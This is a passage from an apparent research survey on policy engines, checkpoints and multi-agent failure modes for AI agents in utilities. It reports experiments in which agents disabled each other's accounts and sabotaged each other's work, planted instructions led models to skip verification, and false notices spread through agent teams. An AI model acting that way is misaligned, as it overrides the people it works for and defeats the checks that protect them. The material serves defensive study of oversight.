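Kaptein and colleagues also set a goal of maximizing the whole fleet's useful work while keeping the expected number of violating tasks within a budget, *B*. The goal includes useful work because an engine could meet any budget by blocking everything. A budget of 0.1 means the organization accepts an average of 0.1 violating tasks at any moment. The engine estimates that average by adding up every task's terminal score, which is the step score at the task's last step.

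The step score formula assumes that violations of different policies are independent. With scores of 0.1 and 0.2, the true chance of at least one violation could be anywhere from 0.2, if the smaller risk occurs only together with the larger one, to 0.3, if they never occur together. That hardly matters for two policies, but 50 policies that each give 0.02 produce a step score of 0.64. If all 50 react to the same doubtful sensor, the true risk could be 0.02, and the engine would block a harmless action. Kaptein and colleagues list this buildup among their open problems and recommend running new policies in a kind of shadow mode before letting them block anything.

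Counting only the score at a task's last step can leave out a risk that the engine accepted earlier. If the pump agent slows its pump at a score of 0.11 and then finishes by writing a log entry that scores 0, the task adds nothing to the budget. The paper argues that step scores already reflect the path, since policies can take earlier steps into account. Its policy against data leaks does so by tracking the most sensitive data that an agent has read, but the definition doesn't require other policies to consider earlier steps. An operator could instead use the same formula to combine the scores of all the steps. Ten steps at 0.01 would give about 0.1, although this overstates the risk if all ten depend on the same sensor.

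The paper also gives a blocked task the score of the action that the engine blocked. If this rule is taken literally, blocking an action with a score of 0.9 would use up 0.9 of the budget even though the action never happened.

For infrastructure, the most serious problem is that an average doesn't show whether violations happen together. Suppose 1,000 tasks each have a 0.0001 chance of a violation, so the expected number is 0.1. If they fail independently, the chance of at least one violation is 9.5 percent, and the chance of two or more is about 0.5 percent. If they all depend on one setting, there could instead be a 0.01 percent chance that all 1,000 fail together. The expected number is still 0.1, but a utility can cope with one stopped pump much more easily than with fifty. Agents that share a model may well fail together, as the next section discusses.

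Kaptein and colleagues note that an organization could assign each violation a penalty. A fixed penalty per task would understate the harm of joint failures, because stopping fifty pumps at once does far more than fifty times the harm of stopping one. The operator therefore needs a separate limit on joint failures. The simplest is a cap on how many pumps may be off at once, which the engine can enforce through the shared state.

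The framework is untested, but the paper does describe a working policy engine from Kyvvu, a company Kaptein and coauthor Khan are affiliated with. Kyvvu's scores are severity ratings, not measured probabilities, so their sum is not yet an expected number of violations. To turn them into probabilities, an operator would need many past actions that people had labeled as violations or not.

### What policy engines have achieved in tests

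Other researchers have measured simpler engines, most of which only allow or block an action. Li and colleagues compared four checkers on 152 recorded agent runs, 72 of which broke a rule. Their own system, VIGIL, checks each action against the whole run so far.

| Checker | Violating runs caught, of 72 | Harmless runs flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec, which applies rules to the pending action | 34 | 12 |
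| Progent, which uses lists of permitted tool calls | 40 | 47 |
| AI reviewer (Claude Opus 4.6) that reads the whole run | 48 | 5 |

Many of these violations depended on the order of actions or on which file an agent had used. On two other test sets, where a single action was usually enough to reveal the violation, AgentSpec caught almost as many as VIGIL. This supports the main claim of "Policies on Paths", that checking some rules requires the history of an agent's actions.

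VIGIL's 10 percent false-alarm rate would be a burden in a real fleet, where violations are much rarer than in the test. If a utility's agents carried out 500 tasks a day and five of those tasks broke a rule, the same rates would mean about five correct alarms and 50 false ones. General-purpose rules can do worse. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay in which such rules caught about 70 percent of attacks but also flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs.

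VIGIL's errors show where these systems are weak. In one run, the agent started a script that created an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between. VIGIL detected only one action, the start of the script. In another run, VIGIL flagged a change to a single appointment because a language model had left out the word "bulk" when translating a rule about bulk calendar changes into a formal rule. The same mistake could happen with a utility's rule about closing several valves.

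*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) tests an engine called FORGE, which tracks what may have influenced each action, even across several agents. A system of five agents that looked up drug labels made 40 unauthorized lookups in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it, and its answers were just as accurate. Trials took 67 seconds each with FORGE instead of 59, mainly because the agents had to ask for approval and try again after a refusal.

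Protection against planted instructions interfered more with useful work. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, FORGE reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1 to 0.9 percent, but the share of harmless tasks the agents completed also fell, from 83.7 to 62.5 percent. A stricter policy, which barred important actions once an agent had read untrusted text, reduced successful attacks to 0.6 percent and completed tasks to 33.2 percent. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian has to read public websites to do its job, so the stricter policy would probably stop most of what it does.

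Blocking an action can also help an agent succeed. In simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised the share of tasks completed from 74.7 to 81.5 percent, because agents often corrected themselves when told why an action was refused. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found a similar gain where the blocked action would have corrupted data that the agent could not repair.

### When the agent and the engine share false data

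In infrastructure, a policy engine often has to predict what an action will do to the physical system, and the prediction depends on measurements and records. *TwinGridShield* (2026) tested an engine that simulates each proposed grid action before releasing it. When its model was accurate, the engine released no unsafe action in 500 trials. It accepted 5.6 percent of unsafe actions when load measurements were off by up to 20 percent, and 30 percent when power lines could carry 20 percent less than the model assumed.

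Deliberately falsified data is much worse. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) simulated a local grid with 26 solar power systems whose owners ask to feed in more power. A request is unsafe if it would push the voltage more than 5 percent above its nominal value. The agent and the engine both relied on data that the solar systems reported through a vendor's cloud service. An attacker who controlled those reports could make the voltage look lower without triggering the usual tests for bad data. The engine then approved 95 percent of unsafe requests. Its agreement with the agent provided almost no assurance, because both relied on the same false data.

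The step score in "Policies on Paths" also has this problem. If every policy reads the same false measurement, they can all return 0, and the combined score will then be 0 no matter how likely the measurement is to be wrong.

To address this, Xia used a check that read four smart meters the attacker did not control, added the voltage rise expected from the request to each reading, and rejected the request if any total exceeded the limit. A second check first carried out only a quarter or half of the request and compared the grid's response with the prediction. Together, the two checks reduced the share of unsafe requests approved to 3.1 percent. They also rejected 22 percent of safe requests, but Xia had chosen requests close to the limit, so this share should be lower in normal operation.

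The engine approved far fewer unsafe requests when each meter could veto a request than when the same four readings were mixed into the overall estimate of the grid's state, where the many false reports outweighed them. With both methods set to reject about the same share of safe requests, the engine approved 8 percent of unsafe requests using vetoes and 32 percent using the mixed estimate.

An attacker who knew the new engine's design did better. At first, the engine approved 87 percent of unsafe requests, because it still predicted the voltage rise from the output that the solar systems reported. After Xia based the prediction on limits that the operator had set, the share fell to 20 percent. Accidental errors in the records were also hard to catch. When the records assigned a solar system to the wrong phase of the three-phase grid, the original engine approved 42 percent of unsafe requests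 and the improved one 12 percent, partly because the smart meters' records had the same error.

A water utility could apply this by checking a pump agent's request against a pressure gauge on a different network from the pump's own sensors. It could also slow the pump by 2 percent first and see whether the pressure falls as expected.

### Should the agent decide when to check?

Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary checks, where the agent calls the policy engine itself, from enforced ones, where no action can bypass the engine. They argue that only enforced checks give a guarantee. Xia's tests with Anthropic's Claude models partly support this. When the models could use the smart meters but did not have to, they usually used them and avoided unsafe approvals. A planted note that verification was unnecessary led to three unsafe approvals, all of which an enforced check would have blocked.

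Xia then gave two of the models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the complete check as a tool. Haiku used it in 93 percent of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Making the check mandatory did not reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining ones were requests the check had wrongly approved. But a simple program that never called the check carried out 72 violations when the check was voluntary and none when it was mandatory. For agents that reliably check their work, a better check may matter more than a stricter requirement. Operators still need the requirement because they cannot know which future version of an agent will stop checking.

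### Rules, duties and AI reviewers

Most of the engines above use fixed rules, such as "block the start of a pump if its outlet valve is not open." The engine gives the same answer every time, and engineers can test the rules before using them. But somebody has to foresee each situation and describe it exactly.

Fixed rules of this kind only allow or forbid. Operators also have duties that begin when they do something permitted. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, propose an engine called AgenticRei that covers these too. Deontic means concerned with duty and permission. A utility could use the four kinds of deontic policy as follows:

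- **Permission:** the planning agent may lower the pressure in a zone at night.
- **Prohibition:** no agent may close a main that supplies a hospital.
- **Obligation:** after lowering the pressure, the agent must notify the fire department within ten minutes.
- **Dispensation:** the agent need not notify the fire department if the fire department asked for the change.

Rules can conflict, for instance when a burst main has to be closed but a rule prohibits closing it because it supplies a hospital. AgenticRei handles this with priority rules that specify which policy takes precedence and who must approve that. It can also apply a rule to a whole category. If the utility adds dialysis clinics to the category "hospital", the prohibition covers them without a new rule, but a clinic left out of the category stays unprotected.

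AgenticRei can block a forbidden action but cannot make an agent fulfill a duty. It passes the duty to the agent, tracks the deadline and raises an alarm if the agent misses it. By then the pressure has been low for ten minutes and the fire department doesn't know. For important duties, the utility could have the engine notify the department itself, or have it block the change until the agent has done so. Joshi and colleagues demonstrate their prototype with worked examples and report its speed, but not how many violations it prevents.

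An AI reviewer is a language model that judges another agent's actions. It can handle situations that no rule covers, such as a repair request that makes no sense given the weather. In the test by Li and colleagues, the AI reviewer raised the fewest false alarms but missed a third of the violations. Its answer may also change between runs, and a planted instruction could mislead both the reviewer and the agent. The safest approach lets an AI reviewer stop an action or send it to a person, but never approve something that a fixed rule forbids.

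Language models can also help write the rules, as in VIGIL and FORGE, while ordinary software enforces them. People then have to compare each formal rule with the original wording, which would have caught the missing word "bulk", and check that every requirement has a rule and every rule is based on a requirement.

### What a checkpoint costs

An engine that must approve every action becomes part of the service. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, are unusually open about the price. They work for Aurite AI, which is testing such a system in a few private pilots. Their five primitives are discovering which agents exist, proving their identity, judging their actions in advance, keeping records that outsiders can verify, and tracking what the agents consist of. The first four work at least partly in the pilots, while the last is not yet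 connected to the approval of actions. The paper gives no measured results, but it names four costs:

- Every action waits for a network round trip, a policy decision and a write to permanent storage.
- Every agent needs a small companion program, called a sidecar, to obtain and renew its credentials. This has been the largest obstacle to adoption.
- If the engine is unreachable, the agents can do nothing.
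- The first agent takes several times as much code as one without these controls, although later agents can reuse most of it.

The delay from checking an action depends heavily on the design. With 32 agents working at once, a typical FORGE decision took 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side. AgenticRei needed less than 10 milliseconds on a single machine. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) reports a typical delay of 127 milliseconds, counted from the end of an agent's step. VIGIL took 270 milliseconds, or 4.38 seconds if a language model first had to translate the rules, which an operator can do in advance.

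Signing records can add to the delay. In a log protected by a chain of hashes, the engine must finish one record before starting the next, so requests from a busy fleet form a queue. Oswal and Cadeddu suggest answering the agent first and signing shortly afterwards. That leaves a brief period in which somebody could alter the record unnoticed, so they treat this choice as a security decision.

The checkpoint also lets operators stop a running agent. In Aurite's system, the engine checks a stop list at every request, so an agent on the list loses its authority at its next action instead of when its credentials expire.

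An engine can also fail without anyone noticing. A component meant to verify records in Aurite's system checked nothing for 50 days while reporting that it was ready. A utility can guard against this by having a test agent request a forbidden action every hour and raising an alarm if the engine does not refuse it.

### When the engine does not answer

During an outage, an engine can either block every action (fail closed) or let every action through (fail open). Oswal and Cadeddu prefer failing closed, since a control that disappears when something goes wrong offers little protection. Kaptein and colleagues call failing closed the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees. Failing open also gives attackers a reason to crash the engine.

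In infrastructure, however, blocking an action can also do harm. A policy engine that works 99.9 percent of the time is unavailable for almost nine hours a year. If a pump overheats while the engine is down and the agent is blocked from stopping it, the safeguard can cause the loss of the pump. A second engine would reduce the outages to about half a minute a year if the two failed independently, but a faulty policy file sent to both could disable them together.

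The utility should therefore decide in advance for each kind of action, instead of choosing one rule for the whole fleet.

| Proposed action | If the engine does not answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Order a spare part | Refuse | A delay costs little |
| Raise an alarm limit | Refuse | A wrong limit can hide a failing pump |
| Slow a pump to save energy | Keep the current speed | The present state is acceptable |
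| Stop an overheating pump | A temperature switch on the motor stops it | Waiting could destroy the motor |
| Start a backup pump when pressure falls | A conventional controller starts it | Refusing could cut off customers |

In the last two rows, the protection does not depend on the agent or the engine. Large research facilities face the same choice when agents control their instruments. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* recommends treating such an agent as a fallible operator, not a safety controller. The control software refuses any out-of-range request before it reaches the hardware, and the existing machine protection and staff override always take precedence.

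An engine at each station would keep working when the central network fails, but it would have no information about what the other stations are doing. The utility could give each station a fixed allowance for these outages. For example, if a zone can spare one of its four pumps, only the agent at one named station may stop its pump while the network is down.

### Fast control loops

Some decisions leave no time for a checkpoint. On a 50-hertz grid, one cycle lasts 20 milliseconds, and protective devices have to disconnect a faulty line within a few cycles. A 127-millisecond delay lasts more than six cycles, and the language model usually takes even longer. Even a typical delay below one millisecond would not make a checkpoint suitable, because protection has to work every time and a busy network can occasionally delay a message much longer.

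Zhang and colleagues therefore keep agents out of protection and of the automatic control that steadies the grid's frequency within seconds. They see agents as useful for decisions that take minutes to days. An agent can still influence a fast control loop by proposing the range within which a conventional controller works. For example, a pump agent might propose a speed range every 15 minutes, such as 70 to 85 percent. The policy engine checks each proposed range once, and the controller then reacts within milliseconds without further checks.

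A pump that jumps between 70 and 85 percent every few seconds stays within its range but could damage the pipes, so the engine must also check for a maximum rate of change. It must also check what would happen if every station went to the same end of its range at once.

Conditions can change after the engine has approved the range, so actions also need to be monitored while they run. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 trials with simulated robots. Their system blocked 96.2 percent of unauthorized actions before they started, about as many as comparable systems did. It also detected 61.3 percent of the violations that arose during an action, whereas systems that checked only beforehand detected none. The 61.3 percent mostly reflects the researchers' decision to set the simulated detectors to notice an average of 60 percent of violations. A utility would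 have to measure how reliably its own pressure and vibration sensors reveal problems before deciding how wide a range its agents may set.

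## How faults spread between agents

A fleet can fail even if a policy engine approves every action, because some faults involve several agents. In a common-mode failure, agents share a model, setting or data source, so one weakness affects all of them even if they never communicate. In propagation, one agent makes an error and others accept it. In a conflict, every agent works as designed, but their combined actions do harm because their goals are incompatible or their information is out of date.

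At the water utility, a wrong vibration limit at all fifty stations would be a common-mode failure, and a crew sent out because of a false report of a worn bearing would be an example of propagation. Two agents would be in conflict if the pressure-planning agent raised the pressure in a zone while a pump agent slowed the pump there to save energy. The remedies differ, since running different models at different stations might reduce common-mode failures but would not stop two agents from working against each other.

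### How often models make the same mistake

Germany's 50.2-hertz rule and the CrowdStrike file were shared, written settings. Agents that run on the same language model can also share weaknesses that appear in no configuration file. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them chose the same name for their code branch. In another experiment, agents competed for a job queue with limited capacity and flooded it. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the queue accepted 117.

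Small random differences can reduce this kind of crowding. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that chose between two resources. Giving each agent in a group a different random number hardly changed the total demand for each resource, but the agents within a group split up better, and nine of 24 groups completed all eight of their jobs. A utility could similarly have each pump agent wait a different random time before restarting its pump after a power failure.

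Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of them.

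People's mistakes seem to overlap less than AI models' do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models included GPT-4o, which is now old, but the trend Kim and colleagues found gives no reason to expect newer models' errors to overlap less.

Adding more models does not remove the risk that they all fail at once. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 math problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent. A standard calculation based on how often pairs of models fail together had predicted 2.1 percent. With only 17 cases the true rate is uncertain, but an operator that measured only pairs would probably underestimate the risk that every model fails at once.

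#### Accuracy matters more than variety

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two models accept the same false statement:

*chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the models' error rates, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently. Suppose two agents check each failing bearing, and each wrongly accepts 10 percent of them as healthy. If their errors were independent, both would miss 1 percent of the failing bearings. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured within a model family, both would miss 4.2 percent. With 0.26, the average across families, both would miss 3.3 percent. If the utility kept two models from the same family but halved their error rates, both would miss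 2 percent, assuming the correlation stayed at 0.36.

The researchers' own tests on 15 models support the same conclusion. They used two methods to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. With one method, the share of false statements that both models accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent when model families were mixed. With the other, it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

One proposed check can find errors that two models share, even when the operator doesn't know the right answer. The operator asks each model about two opposite statements, such as "vibration at station 12 is higher than yesterday" and "vibration at station 12 is lower than yesterday", knowing that exactly one is true. If both models accept both statements, they share an error. This check revealed between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It cannot reveal the rest, in which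 both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

### How an error passes from agent to agent

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in a single agent's instructions, then counted how many other agents adopted it. They tested six common software frameworks for agent teams. In five, every agent came to rely on the false notice, even in some teams that included a reviewer.

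Repetition makes an error more convincing. The researchers' model assumes that each neighbor that has adopted the error gets one chance per round to pass it on:

*chance of adopting the error = 1 − (1 − b)^k*

In networks where all agents messaged each other, each neighbor that had adopted an error had about a 37 percent chance of passing it on. If these chances are independent, an agent with three such neighbors would adopt the error about 75 percent of the time, even if all three had copied it from the same source.

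In the same model, if every agent receives messages from *n* others, an error starts to spread when *b* × *n* is larger than the share of affected agents that drop it each round. With eight neighbors and a *b* of 0.05, more than 40 percent of affected agents would have to drop the error each round to stop it. Removing unnecessary connections therefore helps, even if the agents get no better at detecting errors.

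How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two frameworks where a supervisor agent exchanged messages with several workers, an error planted in the supervisor reached every agent. An error planted in a worker reached 10 percent of the agents in one framework and 16 percent in the other. The utility's scheduling agent has a similarly central role, so its inputs deserve the strictest checks. Xie and colleagues placed the notice in an agent's permanent instructions, which models tend to treat as reliable, so an ordinary mistake in a message would probably spread less easily.

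*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends replacing free text between agents with structured handoffs, which are forms with fixed fields. A pump agent's report could have fields for the station, the sensor, the reading and the time of measurement. If three agents warned of the same worn bearing, the scheduling agent's software could detect that all three warnings came from one reading. It could also reject a report with an empty field instead of letting the agent guess the missing value. A completed form can still contain a false reading, so the utility might require a second sensor to confirm the fault before it sends a crew at night.

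Requiring several agents to agree before acting can lead them to overlook facts that only some of them hold. Anthropic gave groups of four agents shared evidence for a wrong choice, while individual agents held the facts that pointed to the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. When a water main bursts, only one pump agent may have a sensor nearby, and the others should not be able to outvote it.

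### The Amazon Web Services failure of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes one of the clearest recent conflicts between automated processes, although it involved conventional automation rather than AI agents. On the night of October 19, 2025, many AWS services in Northern Virginia failed after two processes applied different plans.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use. Programs find it through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply these plans independently, so the work continues if one copy fails.

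1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. It was, so the Enactor began to apply it, but then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and replaced the newer plan with its old one. It did not repeat its check, which was out of date by then.
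4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and all the addresses in DynamoDB's main entry disappeared.
5. The deletion left the system in a state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

Each program followed its own rules. Running three Enactors protected AWS if one failed, but it also let one undo another's work. A check at the time of writing would have stopped the old plan from being applied, and a clean-up that could not delete a plan in use would have kept the addresses.

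Engineers restored the DNS records after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted about 12 more hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its registrations with many of them and tried to renew every lost registration. There were so many that registrations expired before it could finish, which created more work. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers eventually limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the system. Later, automatic health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived and removed healthy equipment from service until engineers switched off automatic removal.

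AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also said it would test the recovery of its server management system and limit how much capacity its health checks can remove. A water utility could prevent a similar conflict by numbering its pressure plans and having each valve controller refuse any plan numbered lower than the last one it accepted. The check has to be in the controller because an agent's information may be out of date by the time its command arrives.

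Version numbers do not resolve conflicts between agents with incompatible goals. Anthropic told three agents each to convert the same program into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly stopped the others' work. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 percent of the runs ended in a truce, but most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. A utility whose agents pursue both low energy costs and high pressure should decide in advance which goal takes priority.

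### When no agent is responsible for the whole

A fault can also persist because no agent is assigned to deal with it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with a single agent running the same model. In one task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

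The researchers set two goals that could not both be met, to see which one the agents would sacrifice. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a program that treated 27 of them and discharged the other 73 patients would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

Each team had a project manager and eight coders, and each coder built one part of the program. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two.

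The main cause was diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, discover that it missed patients, and fix the problem once they found it. Across all five models, the single agent's programs caught 24 percentage points more cases than the teams' programs. The difference shrank to 4 points after accounting for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

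| Change to the team | Gain in sepsis cases caught, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5, which could be due to chance |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15.2 |
| One coder responsible for the safety of the whole program | 26.4 |
| Safety document and responsible coder | 31.8 |

Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety also failed. Only a safety document combined with one coder responsible for safety worked reliably on every model.

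This remedy would need some changes in infrastructure. The responsible coder could edit any file, including other coders' work. A pump utility that gave one agent the same power over all its equipment would create a valuable target for attackers and a hub from which errors could spread. It would be safer to let that agent only stop actions and call in a person, but this may not work as well. The gap remained when Srinivasan and colleagues only required coders to report concerns to the manager.

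The problem may also occur outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence that any agent in a swarm that carried out a real attack in 2026 tried to report or stop it.

### When agents share a limited resource

The agents in the sepsis task worked toward the same goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person but draw on the same resource. It compared teams of these agents with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone, in 77 scenarios across four settings. The coordinator did better in every setting, but the reasons varied between settings.

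| Setting | What went wrong in teams | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Many agents never acted, and nobody ranked the jobs | An extra agent that directed the others and ranked jobs by value |
| Queue for software changes | Agents merged changes in an order unrelated to their value | Telling all agents the order of priority |
| Clinic appointments | Agents offered urgent patients later dates or other services | Firm instructions to book an appointment the same day |
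| Group orders and bookings | An agent completed the order before it had received a message from another | Blocking the order until the agent had read every message |

With Claude Opus 5, teams that shared a computing budget achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for the coordinator. Teams whose agents could not communicate achieved 7 percent. Larger teams did worse. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66 percent of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 10 percent in teams of sixteen.

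The group orders show how easily stale information causes a conflict. In at least 94 percent of cases, another agent had sent the crucial request to the agent placing the order, but the request had reached that agent's working text in only 47 to 67 percent. When the researchers reran failed attempts with Opus 5, 46 percent succeeded without any change. Letting only one lead agent place orders hardly helped, with 47 percent succeeding, but 73 percent succeeded when the agent had to read all its messages first. A lead agent had helped a great deal with the computing budget, so operators need to find out why a team fails before choosing a remedy.

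In the clinic, teams without direct messages usually did at least as well as teams with them, because all the agents could read shared patient notes. A utility may similarly benefit more from one reliable record of valve positions than from having fifty agents message each other about them.

### How far these results apply to infrastructure

The percentages from these experiments probably do not apply to a water utility. Srinivasan and colleagues chose incompatible goals, and Paliskara and colleagues made every resource scarce, but most days at a utility are easier. A utility also controls its own agents, so it can impose an order of priority that the teams in *Worse Together* did not start with. Conventional limits on the equipment can also block some harmful actions.

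The mechanisms are more likely to carry over. Agents at a utility would also keep separate records, act before a message arrives and leave work outside their own tasks undone. AWS's failure shows that stale information can cause conflict even in large systems that don't use language models. Physical equipment can make the consequences worse, since a reservoir keeps draining while its agents exchange messages.

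Some tests are closer to infrastructure. The falsified reports in Xia's simulated power grid caused a common-mode failure by misleading an agent and its checker through shared data, but the failure did not involve several agents with different tasks. Reid and colleagues mention a trial at the Australian telecom company Telstra in which agents detected an outage and moved critical network functions to healthy hardware. Such a trial can show that agents can restore service, but not whether a team does so as safely as a single agent. An operator could compare the two by giving them the same failures on a digital twin of its own network.

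### Two agents and one reservoir

Small faults can grow in tightly connected systems. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that they can escalate into outages, and that electricity and communications often spread the failure to other sectors. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed, searches for dangerous interactions before they happen. It treats accidents as a problem of control and does not assume that a component has to break. It has four steps:

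1. Define the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who controls what and what information each controller receives.
3. List the control actions that would be unsafe, and when.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

Suppose a reservoir holds 10,000 cubic meters of water, and the utility must keep 2,000 for firefighting. A filling agent runs the pumps that fill the reservoir and tries to use cheap electricity. A supply agent controls the outlet valves and tries to maintain pressure in the city and a neighboring zone. The utility wants to prevent two losses, a flood and a fire that it lacks the water to fight. The dangerous conditions that could lead to them are an overflow and a water volume below 2,000 cubic meters.

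In the control structure, both agents read the same level sensor, and neither receives the other's plans. In the third step of STPA, analysts consider four ways a control action can be unsafe.

| Type of unsafe action | Example at the reservoir |
|---|---|
| An agent does not act when it should | The filling agent leaves the pumps off while the level is low |
| An agent acts when it should not | The supply agent sends water to the neighboring zone while the level is low |
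| An agent acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The supply agent opens the valve before the pumps have started |
| An agent stops too soon or continues too long | The filling agent keeps pumping after the reservoir is full |

The fourth step is to work out how these could happen even if both agents work properly. At 6 p.m. the reservoir holds 4,000 cubic meters. The pumps add 500 an hour and the city uses the same amount, so the level is steady. The filling agent plans to stop the pumps for three hours while electricity is expensive, and expects the level to fall to 2,500, which is safe. The supply agent plans to send an extra 500 an hour to the neighboring zone for three hours, and also expects a safe level of 2,500. If both carry out their plans, the reservoir loses 3,000 cubic meters and ends up with 1,000, half the firefighting reserve.

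The utility can prevent this by making agents reserve water before they use it. At 6 p.m., there are 2,000 cubic meters above the firefighting reserve. If the filling agent reserves 1,500, the supply agent finds only 500 left and has to change its plan. As with the lock for a pressure zone, the reservation system must handle one request at a time. As a backup, a simple float switch could close the valve to the neighboring zone when the level reaches 2,000.

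The same diagram shows the other two kinds of fault. If the level sensor sticks at 4,000, both agents will act on the same false reading. If the filling agent reports that the pumps are running after they have failed, the supply agent may accept the report and open the valve. The utility could install a second sensor and measure the flow through the pumps directly.

STPA does not estimate how likely any of this is, and it cannot find a danger that involves a connection missing from the diagram. It also takes skilled people's time, and they have to revise the analysis whenever the utility adds an agent or gives one a new task.

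### Is it worth running several models?

A utility could run 25 of its pump agents on one model and 25 on another. Suppose each model has a 2 percent chance per year of a fault that stops all the agents running on it. The table uses the formula from Gorbett and colleagues and their cross-family correlation of 0.26. The correlation is only illustrative here, because they measured it on questions rather than equipment.

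| Chance per year | One model | Two models, independent faults | Two models, correlation of 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fifty agents stop | 2% | 0.04% | 0.55% |
| At least 25 agents stop | 2% | 3.96% | 3.45% |

Adding a second model makes a total failure much less likely but nearly doubles the chance of losing half the fleet. The average number of stopped agents is the same in every column, so a risk budget based on averages would not show the difference. The second model helps only if the utility can manage with half its agents, so the utility should use both models in every pressure zone and never run a pump and its only backup on the same model.

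The second model also creates work. Staff have to keep two baselines, adapt instructions to two models and run two staged releases when the vendors retire old versions. In a network, they also have to test how the models work together. One model gives one pairing to test, two models give three (counting each model paired with itself), and four give ten. More configurations mean more chances for a mistake, which could cancel part of the benefit.

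An operator that wants several models should choose them by measured differences, not by brand. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared text from 38 models to measure how differently the models produce it. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. The gain was modest, and the study did not test agents.

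For a small utility, a fixed vibration alarm is probably a better check on a language model than a second language model. It costs little, needs few updates and does not share a language model's training. It would detect fewer kinds of fault, but it would still work if the model failed.

### Why tests of single agents are not enough

Both reservoir agents would pass any test that examined them separately, because each plan is safe on its own and the danger exists only when they act together. Reid and colleagues call this the single-agent evaluation gap. Agents that interact can behave in ways that none of them does alone.

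An operator also cannot estimate the gap between teams and single agents from one task and apply it to another. Claude Mythos Preview had the largest gap in the sepsis task, at 59 percentage points, but the smallest, at 3 points, when Srinivasan and colleagues had agents build a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. The other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points in the recommender task.

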